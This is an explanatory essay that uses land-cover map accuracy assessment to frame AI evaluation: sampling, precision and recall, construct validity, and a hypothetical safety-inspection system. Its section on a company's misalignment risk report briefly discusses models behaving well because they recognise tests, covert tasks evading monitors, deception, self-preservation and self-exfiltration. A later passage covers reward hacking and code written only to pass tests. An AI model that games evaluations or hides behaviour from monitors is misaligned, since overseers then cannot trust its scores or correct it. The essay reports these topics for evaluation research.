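# Reporting AI Evaluation Results: Lessons from the Accuracy Assessment of Land-Cover Maps

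## Land-cover maps, AI evaluations and the single accuracy figure

Accuracy assessment measures how often a classification is right by comparing a sample of its labels with better evidence. Makers of land-cover maps, which show whether each patch of ground is forest, cropland, water or something else, have practised it since the 1970s. People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do similar work. In both fields, a machine labels or answers far more cases than anyone can check, and the public usually sees its quality reported as one percentage, the headline accuracy. That percentage pools easy cases with hard ones and harmless errors with serious ones, so someone who has to act on one kind of output may learn little from it.

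### Making and checking a land-cover map

Most land-cover maps start from satellite images. The sensor records how strongly each small square of ground, or pixel, reflects light at several wavelengths. Many current global maps have pixels 10 to 30 metres across; twenty years ago 500 metres or more was normal. A computer program, the classifier, then gives every pixel one class from the map's legend. According to *Global Land Cover Validation* (Strahler, Boschetti and colleagues, 2006), the most successful classifiers compare each pixel's measurements over the year with training data, which are examples whose land cover someone has already identified. A pixel that turns green in spring and fades in autumn resembles the examples of deciduous forest, so the classifier gives it that label.

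Climate modellers assign physical properties, such as reflectivity, to each class on a land-cover map. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026; EO stands for Earth observation) points out that forest-carbon claims under the United Nations climate convention rely on mapped estimates of forest extent and change.

A land-cover map's appearance is no guide to its quality. *Key Issues in Rigorous Accuracy Assessment of Land Cover Products*, Stehman and Foody's review of the field's first half-century, describes a map that has not been assessed as "nothing more than a pretty picture". They write that standard software makes such maps trivially easy to produce. A change of training examples, algorithm or image can produce a very different map of the same place, and regional and global maps typically disagree about much of the area they cover.

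To check a map, the assessor picks a sample of pixels and finds a reference label for each, which she treats as correct. The label may come from a visit to the site, but budgets are limited, so an interpreter often reads it from images much finer than those used to make the map. She then compares the map's labels with the reference labels. *Design and Analysis for Thematic Map Accuracy Assessment* (Stehman and Czaplewski, 1998) defines map accuracy as the extent to which the two agree, and divides the assessment into sampling design, response design and analysis.

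The sampling design is the protocol for choosing which pixels to check. The response design covers all the rules and evidence assessors use to assign reference labels and decide whether the map agrees with them. Even deciding whether a pixel is forest requires such rules. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a map that uses the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's definition of forest, which sets a minimum area of half a hectare. On that map, a 30-metre pixel full of trees is forest only if it belongs to a patch of at least six such pixels, so an assessor who looked at the one pixel alone could assign the wrong reference label. The analysis consists of the formulas that turn the comparisons into estimates for the whole map, and a statement of how uncertain those estimates are.

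Reference labels contain errors too. Strahler and colleagues concede that, strictly speaking, an assessor measures agreement with the reference data. Tyukavina and colleagues avoid the common term "ground truth", partly for this reason.

### Where the rules for maps come from

The earliest assessments were small and, by later standards, loose. Stehman and Foody found tables of errors for crop classifications in the first volumes of the journal *Remote Sensing of Environment*, around 1970. In a 1975 study, people with no experience of airborne radar images tried to identify the land cover of 32 objects in Melbourne, Florida, and the author reported simply the proportion they got right. In 1980 a team checked a wetland map in South Carolina along two lines that were not placed at random, and gave error rates without any measure of their uncertainty. Researchers at the time often considered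 a map acceptable if it was 85% accurate. Strahler and colleagues later called that target relatively subjective and said it does not suit every map or use.

Methods accumulated through the 1980s, and Congalton reviewed many of them in 1991. But in 1998 Stehman and Czaplewski complained that, despite the many articles on the topic, nobody had fully described the basic structure of a statistically rigorous assessment. They supplied that structure by dividing an assessment into three parts. They also insisted on a probability sample, in which every case in the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection.

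The first international guidelines, by Strahler and colleagues, followed in 2006. The Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), which coordinates space agencies' Earth-observing programmes, had a working group write down what specialists had agreed at workshops in Ispra in 2003 and Boston in 2004. Strahler and colleagues wanted mapping projects to divide their effort about equally among preparing data, classifying it and validating the result. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013), which the journal published in 2014, covered formulas in more detail. It dealt with maps of change, such as deforestation, and with estimating the area of each class, which the 2006 guidelines had not addressed. Olofsson and colleagues preferred "good practice" to "best practice" on the ground that no single approach suits every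 project. They expected most projects to fall short somewhere, and asked them to document and justify the departures.

The current rules are in the CEOS protocol by Tyukavina and colleagues, which replaced the 2006 guidelines. A draft went out for comment in August 2024, and the version endorsed by the CEOS working group is dated November 2025. Strahler's group had already called an unvalidated map an untested hypothesis. Tyukavina and colleagues repeat the phrase and conclude that nobody should use such a map as a source of information. They also ask for at least 30% of a mapping budget to go to accuracy assessment.

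Volunteers in the community wrote all of this guidance, and nobody is required to follow it. Its influence comes mostly from journal reviewers, who expect a proper assessment, and from a public list of validated maps that CEOS maintains. The successive guidelines are also not independent of one another. Stephen Stehman of the State University of New York helped write every one of them, from 1998 to 2025, and Giles Foody helped write all but the first, so their agreement reflects one continuing line of work more than separate discoveries of the same rules. Tyukavina and colleagues report that many global maps are still published without an independent, rigorous validation, and Sialelli and colleagues connect the large number of poorly validated maps with machine learning, which has made maps easier to produce.

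### What an AI evaluation consists of

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an evaluation as a test in which someone gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to the output to measure success. Each input and its success criteria form a test case. The grading logic, called the grader, may be a program, a second AI model or a person.

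An automatic grader is a program or model that scores outputs without a human. For a question with one right answer, it may only compare two strings of text. For a coding task, it runs a suite of tests on the repaired software. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, a solution passes if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. When no program can verify the answer, evaluators often give the output to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with a rubric that describes good and bad responses. The evaluator then combines the results into a score. According to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, that score is often a single accuracy metric, the proportion of correct outputs across the benchmark's items.

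The parts of a map assessment and of an AI evaluation correspond closely enough to share one vocabulary.

| Term | For a land-cover map | For an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A pixel | A test case |
| Verdict | The class on the map | The system's output |
| Target population | All pixels in the mapped region | All cases about which the evaluator makes a claim |
| Sampling design | Rules for choosing pixels to check | Rules for choosing test cases |
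| Reference label | Land cover found by a visit or in finer images | An answer key or an expert's conclusion |
| Response design | Rules for labelling pixels and deciding agreement | Rules for writing the answer key, plus the grader |
| Analysis | Estimates of accuracy, with their uncertainty | The score, with its uncertainty |

The analogy between land-cover maps and AI evaluations is weakest for the target population. A finished map has a fixed extent and fixed labels, so the population is every pixel on it. An AI system keeps producing outputs for cases that may not exist yet, and it can answer the same question differently on a second run. NIST therefore distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a system's performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The two estimates may be close while their uncertainty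 differs considerably. In NIST's comparison of language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The outputs also differ in form. A map's legend is a closed list of classes, and in a good legend exactly one class fits each pixel. A language model may return three paragraphs of prose, which the evaluator has to reduce to a verdict before tabulating errors. The rules for doing so become part of the response design.

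AI evaluation also lacks the long history of guidelines that map assessment has. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied a draft guide in January 2026, says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". Later that year, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, issued its own guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers choosing, running and debugging evaluations but excludes the interpretation of results.

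### Checkable quantities and inferential judgments

A checkable quantity is an output that someone can verify with little effort and without dispute, such as a date, a count or a passed test. An inferential judgment goes beyond what anyone can observe directly, and verifying it takes expertise or further evidence. Anthropic gives an example of each from AI research assistants. A grader can check an answer about a company's third-quarter revenue by looking for an exact match. Experts may disagree, however, on whether a market survey is comprehensive.

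The two differ in how much effort it takes to verify an answer, which has little to do with how hard the answer is to find. BrowseComp, a benchmark in which AI agents search the web for facts, uses questions meant to be hard to solve and easy to verify. A system could do very well on it and still give poor advice.

Map makers draw a similar distinction between land cover and land use. When a forestry company fells a stand of trees, a good recent image is enough to confirm that the tree cover has gone. Whether the land is still forest in the land-use sense depends on what people intend to do with it, so a clearcut in a working forest still counts as forest. Tyukavina and colleagues note that assessing a land-use class requires additional information about that intention, which no one can derive directly from the imagery. An assessor with only images could produce a sound accuracy figure for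 tree cover but not for forest use, even though a map might label either one "forest".

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score, so that they measure a proxy instead of what they care about. It wants evaluators to treat that decision as an explicit step in the design. An evaluator who skips this step can easily report a headline accuracy that covers only the automatically checkable part of a system's work, but that readers take to cover all of it.

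### 100,000 inspection reports

Suppose a safety authority has 100,000 written reports from site inspections. An AI system extracts dates, sites and instrument readings from all of them, and 99% of the extracted data is correct. It also classifies each report by whether it shows a serious safety risk, flagging 4,000 and clearing 96,000. The authority sends engineers to the flagged sites and files the other reports.

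The dates, sites and readings can be checked directly. A clerk can compare the pressure on the page with the pressure in the database in a few seconds, and a second clerk will get the same result. The verdict on risk is harder to check because it is a judgment inferred from the page. A given pressure may be harmless in a new vessel and alarming in one with an overdue repair, and the inspector may have mentioned corrosion without recording its depth. Two experienced engineers could read the same page and disagree, and it might take a visit to settle the matter.

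The authority acts on the verdict, but a supplier could advertise the system as "99% accurate" and defend the claim because 99% of the extracted items are correct. Nobody can work out from that figure how many of the 4,000 flags deserve a visit, or how many serious risks are in the 96,000 reports on file.

In the terms of the table above, the target population is the 100,000 reports, each report corresponds to a pixel, and the legend's two classes are "serious risk" and "no serious risk".

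### Overall accuracy, precision and recall

To assess the verdicts, an evaluator needs a reference label for each report she checks. Here the label is the conclusion of engineers who have enough evidence to judge. Comparing the verdicts with the reference labels produces an error matrix, often called a confusion matrix. With two classes, it has four cells.

| | Reference label: serious risk | Reference label: no serious risk |
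|---|---|---|
| **System flags the report** | Correct flag | False alarm |
| **System clears the report** | Missed risk | Correct clearance |

Overall accuracy is the share of all cases in the population where the verdict matches the reference label. It combines correct flags with correct clearances and does not distinguish false alarms from missed risks.

Precision, calculated from the top row, is the share of cases assigned to a class that truly belong to it. In this example, it is the share of flagged reports that do show a serious risk. Recall, calculated from the left-hand column, is the share of cases truly belonging to a class that the system finds. Here, it is the share of reports showing a serious risk that the system flags. False alarms lower precision, and missed risks lower recall.

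Remote sensing specialists call precision "user's accuracy" and recall "producer's accuracy". A map's user wants to know how often spots marked as forest really are forest, whereas its producer wants to know how much of the real forest the map has captured. One mislabelled pixel can lower both kinds of accuracy. If the map shows a patch of forest as cropland, Tyukavina and colleagues count an error of omission from forest and an error of commission into cropland.

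A system's makers can often improve one measure by letting the other get worse, as Strahler and colleagues observe of maps. If the inspection system flagged reports on weaker evidence, it would tend to miss fewer risks and raise more false alarms. Whether that is better depends on how bad a wasted visit is compared with an accident.

Overall accuracy is least informative when the class of interest is rare. A class's prevalence is the share of the population that truly belongs to it. When the prevalence of serious risk is low, correct clearances make up most of the counts in the matrix. A system that cleared every report without reading it would then have high overall accuracy but zero recall for serious risk. Tyukavina and colleagues warn that readers may misinterpret high overall accuracy when the land-cover class they care about is small, and ask for figures for each class alongside it.

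Precision is usually easier to estimate than recall. An evaluator can sample the 4,000 flagged reports and have engineers check them. Recall also depends on the missed risks, an unknown number of which are scattered among the 96,000 reports that the authority has stopped reading.

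## Stating which judgment the decision rests on

An evaluator can build an error matrix for any verdict a system produces, even one that nobody acts on. Before testing, she should therefore write down the decision someone will make with the output, the judgment behind it, the checkable quantities that judgment depends on, and the evidence that could verify each quantity. If she waits until she has the results, she can choose whichever definition of success makes the system look best. Tyukavina and colleagues similarly advise map makers to plan the validation before making the map.

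### Working back from a decision

The safety authority has to decide which sites its engineers visit and which reports it files without a visit. That decision rests on the judgment "this report shows a serious safety risk", which is still too ambiguous to test. It could mean that the site is dangerous, or only that the inspector's account gives reason to think so. A system that reads only the report can't detect a cracked valve that the inspector missed, and an authority expecting a list of dangerous sites would want to know that.

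A testable definition might be that a report shows a serious risk if qualified engineers conclude that the conditions it describes could kill or badly injure someone before the next scheduled inspection. The engineers may consult the site's maintenance log, and they visit the site if the documents leave them in doubt. This definition excludes the unnoticed valve, and the evaluator should tell her readers so.

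| Statement | Kind | Evidence that could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| The report records a pressure of 14 bar on 3 March | Checkable quantity | The page itself |
| A repair was overdue on that date | Checkable quantity | The maintenance log |
| Corrosion had weakened the vessel | Inferential judgment | A thickness measurement at the site and an engineer's interpretation of it |
| The report shows a serious risk | Inferential judgment | The conclusion of engineers who have the report, the log and, if necessary, a visit |

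The supplier's 99% figure covers statements like the pressure reading but not the overdue repair, because the log is a separate document that the system never receives.

Even when 99% of extracted items are correct, many reports can contain an error. Suppose a verdict depends on five extracted items and errors occur independently. The probability that all five are correct is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, so roughly 4,900 of the 100,000 reports have at least one wrong item among the five. That is more reports than the system flags. Many of these errors will be harmless. A wrong digit in a site's postcode, for example, does not change the danger. In other reports, the system will extract every item correctly and still misjudge the risk. The verdicts can therefore be more or less accurate than the extraction.

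### Tree cover and forest

Map makers face the same problem with the word "forest". Tyukavina and colleagues define land cover as the observed physical or biological cover of the ground, and land use as the arrangements, activities and inputs by which people produce, change or maintain that cover. They prefer to separate the two but concede that most maps mix them. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization defines forest as a land use, whereas a widely used global map that Matthew Hansen and colleagues published in 2013 records the presence or absence of tree cover. The two definitions differ on land that a forestry company has just felled.

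| Site on the day of the image | Tree cover? | Forest as a land use? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing timber plantation | Yes | Yes |
| Clear-cut that the owner will replant | No | Yes |
| Clear-cut that the owner will plough for crops | No | No |

Images do not show the owner's plans, so an assessor who labels the two clear-cuts by land use needs other evidence, such as a felling licence with a replanting condition, a management plan or a conversation with the owner. An image taken five years later might also show how the land is used, but it would come too late for this year's map. None of this evidence is perfect, because owners change their plans.

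Confusing the definitions can produce a large error even when every measurement is sound. Suppose companies fell 1,000 hectares of trees in a region in one year, and owners will replant 700 of them. An assessor with good images could confirm the 1,000 hectares almost exactly. But a ministry that wants to know how much land has left forestry needs to count only the 300 hectares that won't be replanted, and would overstate the loss more than threefold if it reported 1,000. Someone estimating the carbon held in living trees would overestimate it by using a land-use map, which still counts the 700 bare hectares as forest.

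Grazing causes a similar problem because satellites cannot sense human activity directly. Tyukavina and colleagues note that maps sometimes show farm pasture as natural grassland. They also warn that maps updated in near real time may show a flood or a seasonal burn as a change of land cover without indicating that it is temporary. People who ask whether land has changed therefore have to say how long a change must last before anyone can choose the evidence.

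An assessor who needs both answers can give each sampled site two reference labels, one for cover and one for use, and report an accuracy for each. The evaluator of the inspection system can likewise score the extracted data and the risk verdict separately for each report.

### Does accuracy fall as inference grows?

One might expect a system to do worse as questions go further beyond what is plainly visible, and one test on aircraft fits that expectation. Tanner (2026) describes this benchmark in *AI Can Count Aircraft from Space. Understanding Them Requires a World Model*. He and his colleagues published it in Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science as *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Geospatial Object Identification and Enumeration in Overhead Imagery*. They gave 300 small satellite images to nine multimodal models (language models that also accept pictures) and had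 each model count the aircraft and sort them into seven categories, with no training or worked examples for the task.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on both tasks, with nearly 88% at counting and around 55% at classifying. Most of the models scored between 74% and 80% at counting but, apart from Gemini, most scored only 25% to 33% at classifying. Averaging Gemini's two scores would give a headline accuracy of about 71%, which doesn't describe its performance on either task. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores themselves are weak evidence about current systems.

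Tanner, a vice-president at Innodata, a company that sells AI training data and evaluation services, attributes the gap to the models' lack of physical understanding, but the errors he describes may have a simpler explanation. The models often confused large civil transport aircraft with small ones, and nobody had told them how many metres each pixel covered. Size is hard for anyone to judge without a scale. Tanner's team has since tried putting the scale in the prompt, among other changes, and he reports early signs that better prompts help. An aircraft's size is also a checkable quantity for anyone who can measure its wingspan. The study is therefore good evidence that skill at one question about an image does not carry over to another, but weaker evidence about inferential judgments in general.

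However, *What Can Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning Measure?* (Proctor, Carleton and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study. Its 115 standardised experiments tested how well a general-purpose machine-learning method could use a composite high-resolution image of the Earth to predict conditions that people had measured on the ground. The predictions were scored by R², the share of the variation between places that they account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average everywhere. On average, the method accounted for roughly half the variation. It generally did as well on social variables as on natural ones, with an R² of 0.55 for both female literacy and the diversity of bird species.

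A satellite image can't directly show whether a woman can read or how many bird species live in an area. The method presumably estimates literacy from visible features that tend to accompany it, such as roads and buildings. The result from Proctor and colleagues shows that a judgment about something invisible can be fairly accurate when it correlates closely enough with something visible. It does not settle whether accuracy falls as judgments require more inference, because the comparison was between society and nature, and both of these examples require inferring well beyond what the image shows.

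How accurate the predictions need to be depends on the decision. With an R² of 0.55, the typical error is √(1 − 0.55), or about 0.67, times the standard deviation of the true values. If literacy rates varied between districts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a district's prediction would typically be off by about 13 points. That may be accurate enough for choosing where to send a survey team but much too rough for setting one district's school budget. Proctor and colleagues could calculate the error only because someone had already measured the ground conditions.

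### Construct validity

Construct validity is the quality psychologists look for in tests of traits, such as personality, that nobody can verify directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for AI benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon the benchmark is meant to measure. The paper divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, and considers these alongside the claim its makers draw from the results. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer.

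If a task is only weakly linked to the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the claim can be unsupported even if the scoring is flawless. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters therefore choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes two checks that evaluators can apply to their own plans. Content validity is whether a test covers everything it is meant to measure or only the easily measured part. Criterion validity is whether the score agrees with an outside standard, such as performance in real use. The inspection system's 99% lacks content validity as a measure of risk detection because it covers only extraction, the easy part of the job. To check criterion validity, the evaluator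 would have to compare the system's score with engineers' conclusions. Caban also cites an audit of ten benchmarks for AI agents. It found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one benchmark, so those passes, though checkable, were not evidence of skill at booking flights.

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers attend to this. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Using keyword searches, a language model and then human readers, they narrowed these to 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. A group of 29 experts answered a fixed set of questions about each article.

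In 78.2% of the articles, the authors defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Exact matching was used to score 81.3% of the benchmarks and was the only metric in 40.7%, while 13.0% used human ratings. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. The authors gave any evidence of construct validity in only 53.4% of the articles, and compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting in 31.2%.

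These percentages come from expert judgment. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The exact figures therefore deserve some caution, and they describe published academic benchmarks, not companies' private tests. Still, the main finding would hold unless the reviewers were wrong about a great many articles. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define precisely what they measure, acknowledge which aspects they exclude, and measure components separately.

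### A claim of low catastrophic risk

Engineers can visit a site to settle whether a report shows a serious risk, but some safety judgments can't be checked this way. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave a "low" rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues objectives its developers did not intend. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the previous rating was "very low".

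Nobody can check that rating against a sample of outcomes, because the catastrophe has not happened and there is no population of similar companies in which to count how often one occurs. Anthropic instead argued for the rating with eight main claims. Comparing some of these claims with the kind of result a test can produce makes the gap between evidence and conclusion easier to see.

| What a test can record | What Anthropic infers |
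|---|---|
| How often a model misbehaves in test scenarios | Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is very unlikely |
| How often a model completes a hidden task without a monitor noticing | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| How often monitoring catches misbehaviour in trials | Catastrophic harm from known misalignment is likely to be mitigated |

Anthropic supports the claim about undetected misalignment with four lesser claims about experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It takes each to show only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but argues that together they make it "very unlikely". That reasoning is sound if the four claims could fail only independently of one another. But if models can tell when they are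 being tested and behave well because of it, good results from the earlier and current models would be misleading for the same reason, and combining them would add little assurance. Anthropic lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

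Outsiders can do even that much only if a rating is published with the reasons for it. One of Anthropic's eight claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. To the extent that the "low" rating depends on this claim, it will stop being reassuring as the models improve, and readers could not tell this from the rating alone.

METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's February conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. This is different from finding the conclusion false.

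The wider evidence on loss of control over AI systems has the same weakness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three members of the team independently rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, covered its full scope and would generalise to real deployment. No study rated highly on generalising. The team suspects that no study of the most dangerous properties could responsibly do so, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape and copy itself would be dangerous.

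### When a proxy can stand in for the judgment

Proxies are often useful, as in the predictions of female literacy, where Proctor and colleagues had ground measurements and could say how far off their predictions were. The inspection system's supplier might argue that nobody needs to measure the judgment directly, because extraction is easy to check and a system that reads reports carefully probably judges them well too. That is plausible, but the supplier has so far offered no measurements to support it.

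To test the story, the evaluator needs engineers' conclusions for a sample of the authority's own reports. She can then compare how often the system's verdict is right when it extracted everything correctly with how often it is right when it made an extraction error. If the two proportions are about equal, extraction accuracy doesn't help identify which verdicts to trust. If they differ, she should report both with their uncertainty, separately for flagged and cleared reports, because the authority treats those differently.

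An authority choosing between suppliers needs another kind of correlation, one that shows whether systems that extract better also judge better. Even a strong correlation across many systems would not identify which of one system's 4,000 flags are false alarms.

Correlations across systems can also mislead. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Two benchmarks of the same concept should produce similar rankings, and more similar ones than benchmarks of different concepts do. Safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same concept often correlated only weakly. Benchmarks of capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning often correlated as strongly across concepts as within them, so a high correlation between two of them may reflect little more than general ability.

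BBQ-accuracy, a benchmark of social bias, produced rankings closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. Desai and colleagues note that weak agreement between benchmarks may mean that one is invalid, or that two sound benchmarks interpret a vague concept differently. In either case, the fact that two benchmarks share a label is not evidence that one's score can substitute for the other's.

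A proxy that worked for last year's system may also fail for a stronger one. Once every system extracts 99% of the data correctly, extraction accuracy no longer distinguishes systems that judge risk well from those that judge it badly. Developers may also train a system towards the proxy and raise its score without improving its judgment, as when a model writes code that passes its tests but that a project's maintainers would not accept. Uuk and colleagues discuss two studies of reward hacking, in which a model obtains a high score by means its designers did not intend. In these studies, simple gaming of the score rarely developed into tampering with the reward itself, and did so under artificial conditions. They add that their evidence comes from models available up to mid-2025 and does not establish the limits of what more capable models might do.

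Map makers could have the same problem with clear-cuts. In a region where owners have always replanted, an assessor could label every clear-cut as forest and nearly always be right. If the price of soybeans then doubled and owners began to plough the land instead, the rule would start to fail even though the images looked the same. For the same reason, the safety authority would need engineers to judge a new sample of reports after any major upgrade of its system, even if extraction accuracy had stayed at 99%.

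## Choosing which cases to check

Engineers can't judge all 100,000 inspection reports, so the evaluator has to estimate the system's accuracy from a sample. How she draws the sample determines which reports her conclusions cover and how precise her estimate is. Map makers usually start from a complete list of cases, and she can do the same because the system has already produced a verdict on every report.

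### Population, unit and list

She first defines the target population. "All inspection reports" could mean every report the authority has ever received or only last year's. Suppose the 100,000 reports are all those received last year, including some handwritten ones that are hard to read. If she leaves those out to save time, her results will apply only to typed reports, and she has to tell her readers that.

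She also defines the unit she samples and scores. Here it is a report, because the system gives one verdict per report. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a common mistake in which assessors sample blocks of pixels and score each block as a whole. The resulting accuracy describes a coarser map than the one people use. The evaluator would make the same mistake if she scored whole sites and counted the system as right whenever it had flagged at least one report from a dangerous site. The authority could not learn from her figure how often a single verdict is right.

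The list of units is called the sampling frame. Every report should appear on it exactly once, because a report listed twice is more likely to be selected and a missing report can't be selected at all. Some populations can't be listed, such as the points on a continuous surface, so map assessors who sample points draw random coordinates inside the region's boundary.

### Drawing a probability sample

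A unit's inclusion probability is its chance of ending up in the sample. For a probability sample, the evaluator must know this chance, and it must be above zero for every unit. If a computer picks 1,000 of the 100,000 reports at random, each report has an inclusion probability of 1%. This is a simple random sample, so she can generalise from it. Olofsson (2025), in *Accuracy and Area Estimation*, points out that the share of correct units in such a sample estimates the chance that any unit on the map is correct.

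Samples chosen for convenience do not allow this. An assessor who checks only sites near roads gives remote land an inclusion probability of zero. People who build AI benchmarks from whatever questions are at hand have a similar problem. An evaluator who lets engineers pick reports from sites they know would learn little about the other sites.

Stehman and Foody reduce the choice of a probability design to three questions: whether to divide the population into strata, whether to draw units in clusters, and whether to select at random or at regular intervals. On the first two, they advise readers to "stratify for objectives, cluster for costs".

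Clusters are groups of units that enter the sample together. The evaluator could draw 50 sites and have engineers judge every report from each, which would save a lot of travel. But reports from one site tend to resemble one another, so a tenth report from the same site adds less information than a report from a new one. Olofsson and colleagues cite Gallego's study of land cover in Europe, in which a square of 10 by 10 kilometres gave no more information than 25 separate random points. They recommend clusters only when the saving is substantial.

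Systematic sampling takes reports at regular intervals, say every hundredth one on the list, from a random starting point. On a map, this spreads the sample evenly and usually makes estimates somewhat more precise. The estimates could be unreliable if errors recurred at the same interval, though Tyukavina and colleagues think this should happen very rarely. A more practical drawback is that systematic samples are hard to resize. For example, halving the spacing of a map grid quadruples the number of points. With simple random selection, the evaluator can add any number of reports later. If engineers judge the reports in random order, she can also stop early when the money runs out and still have a probability sample.

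People often spoil a good design after drawing the sample. Some map assessors discard points that fall close together because they believe the observations must be independent. Tyukavina and colleagues say that the standard estimates do not require independence, and that discarding points changes the inclusion probabilities in ways that may be impossible to work out. An evaluator who removes near-duplicate reports from her sample creates the same problem. If she wants to exclude them, she should remove them from the list before drawing the sample and limit her claim to the shorter list.

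Some of the sampled reports may also be impossible to judge, perhaps because the site has closed. Replacing them with easier ones would bias the sample towards easy cases. Olofsson and colleagues assign such units an inclusion probability of zero and ask assessors to report how many there were. If there are many, nobody can calculate how well the rest represent the population, and readers have to rely on judgment.

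Readers can check little of this unless the evaluator documents it. Stehman and Foody cite a review of 209 articles on map accuracy, only a third of which described how the assessors chose their sample. They suggest publishing or archiving the sampled locations before collecting reference labels, so that others can see whether any were later moved or dropped. An evaluator can do the same with a list of report numbers.

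### Using the system's verdicts as strata

The system flagged 4% of the reports, so if engineers checked a simple random sample of 1,000, they would judge about 40 flagged reports and 960 cleared ones. If they found a serious risk in 28 of the 40 flagged reports, the estimated precision would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 84%. (Across repeated samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.) If the true precision were 56%, the authority would waste nearly half its visits, and if it were 84%, fewer than one in five.

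Stratified sampling solves this. The evaluator divides the population into strata, with every case in exactly one, and samples each stratum separately. She can make the 4,000 flagged reports one stratum and the 96,000 cleared reports another, then draw as many from each as she likes. Olofsson and colleagues recommend this design for most map assessments, with the map's own classes as strata.

It may sound circular to use a system's verdicts in a test of those verdicts. But the verdicts determine only how many reports she draws from each pile, and have no influence on which ones come up within a pile or on what the engineers conclude about them. Within each pile, chance alone decides, so the share of correct verdicts in the sample is, on average over all possible samples, the share in the pile. She also knows the size of each pile exactly. Overall accuracy is therefore

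A = 0.04 × a₁ + 0.96 × a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the shares of correct verdicts among flagged and cleared reports. If she puts unbiased estimates of a₁ and a₂ into this formula, the result is unbiased too, whether she drew 40 flagged reports or 400.

A stratified estimate of the number of serious risks is right on average even if the system's verdicts are useless. Suppose the system flagged 4% of reports at random. Serious risks would be about as common among the flagged reports as among the rest, so stratifying would not make the estimate more precise. Better verdicts do make it more precise, because the reports within each stratum are more alike.

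Stehman and Foody call it a myth that a sample must contain each class in the same proportion as the population. An evaluator can give cases unequal chances of selection as long as she knows those chances and weights her results accordingly. An unweighted average of all the sampled reports would be biased.

The strata stay fixed once she has drawn the sample. If the supplier updates the system and some verdicts change, each sampled report keeps the weight it had under the old verdicts. She can use the engineers' conclusions on the same reports to score the new version or a competitor's system. Those estimates will probably be less precise because she chose the strata to suit the first system.

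She can't stratify by true class, because she would have to know the right answer for all 100,000 reports before sampling. This is another reason recall is harder to estimate than precision. She can choose how many flagged reports to check, but not how many truly serious ones her sample will include.

### How many cases to check

The standard error of an estimate measures how much it typically varies from one sample to another. For a proportion p in a simple random sample of n cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. If d is the margin the evaluator will accept on each side, and z is 1.96, the number of cases she needs is

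n = z²p(1 − p) / d²

Tyukavina and colleagues give the example of an assessor who expects a map to be 90% accurate and wants to estimate its accuracy to within 2 percentage points. She needs 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02², or 864 cases. A margin of 1 point would take four times as many, because the formula divides by the square of the margin.

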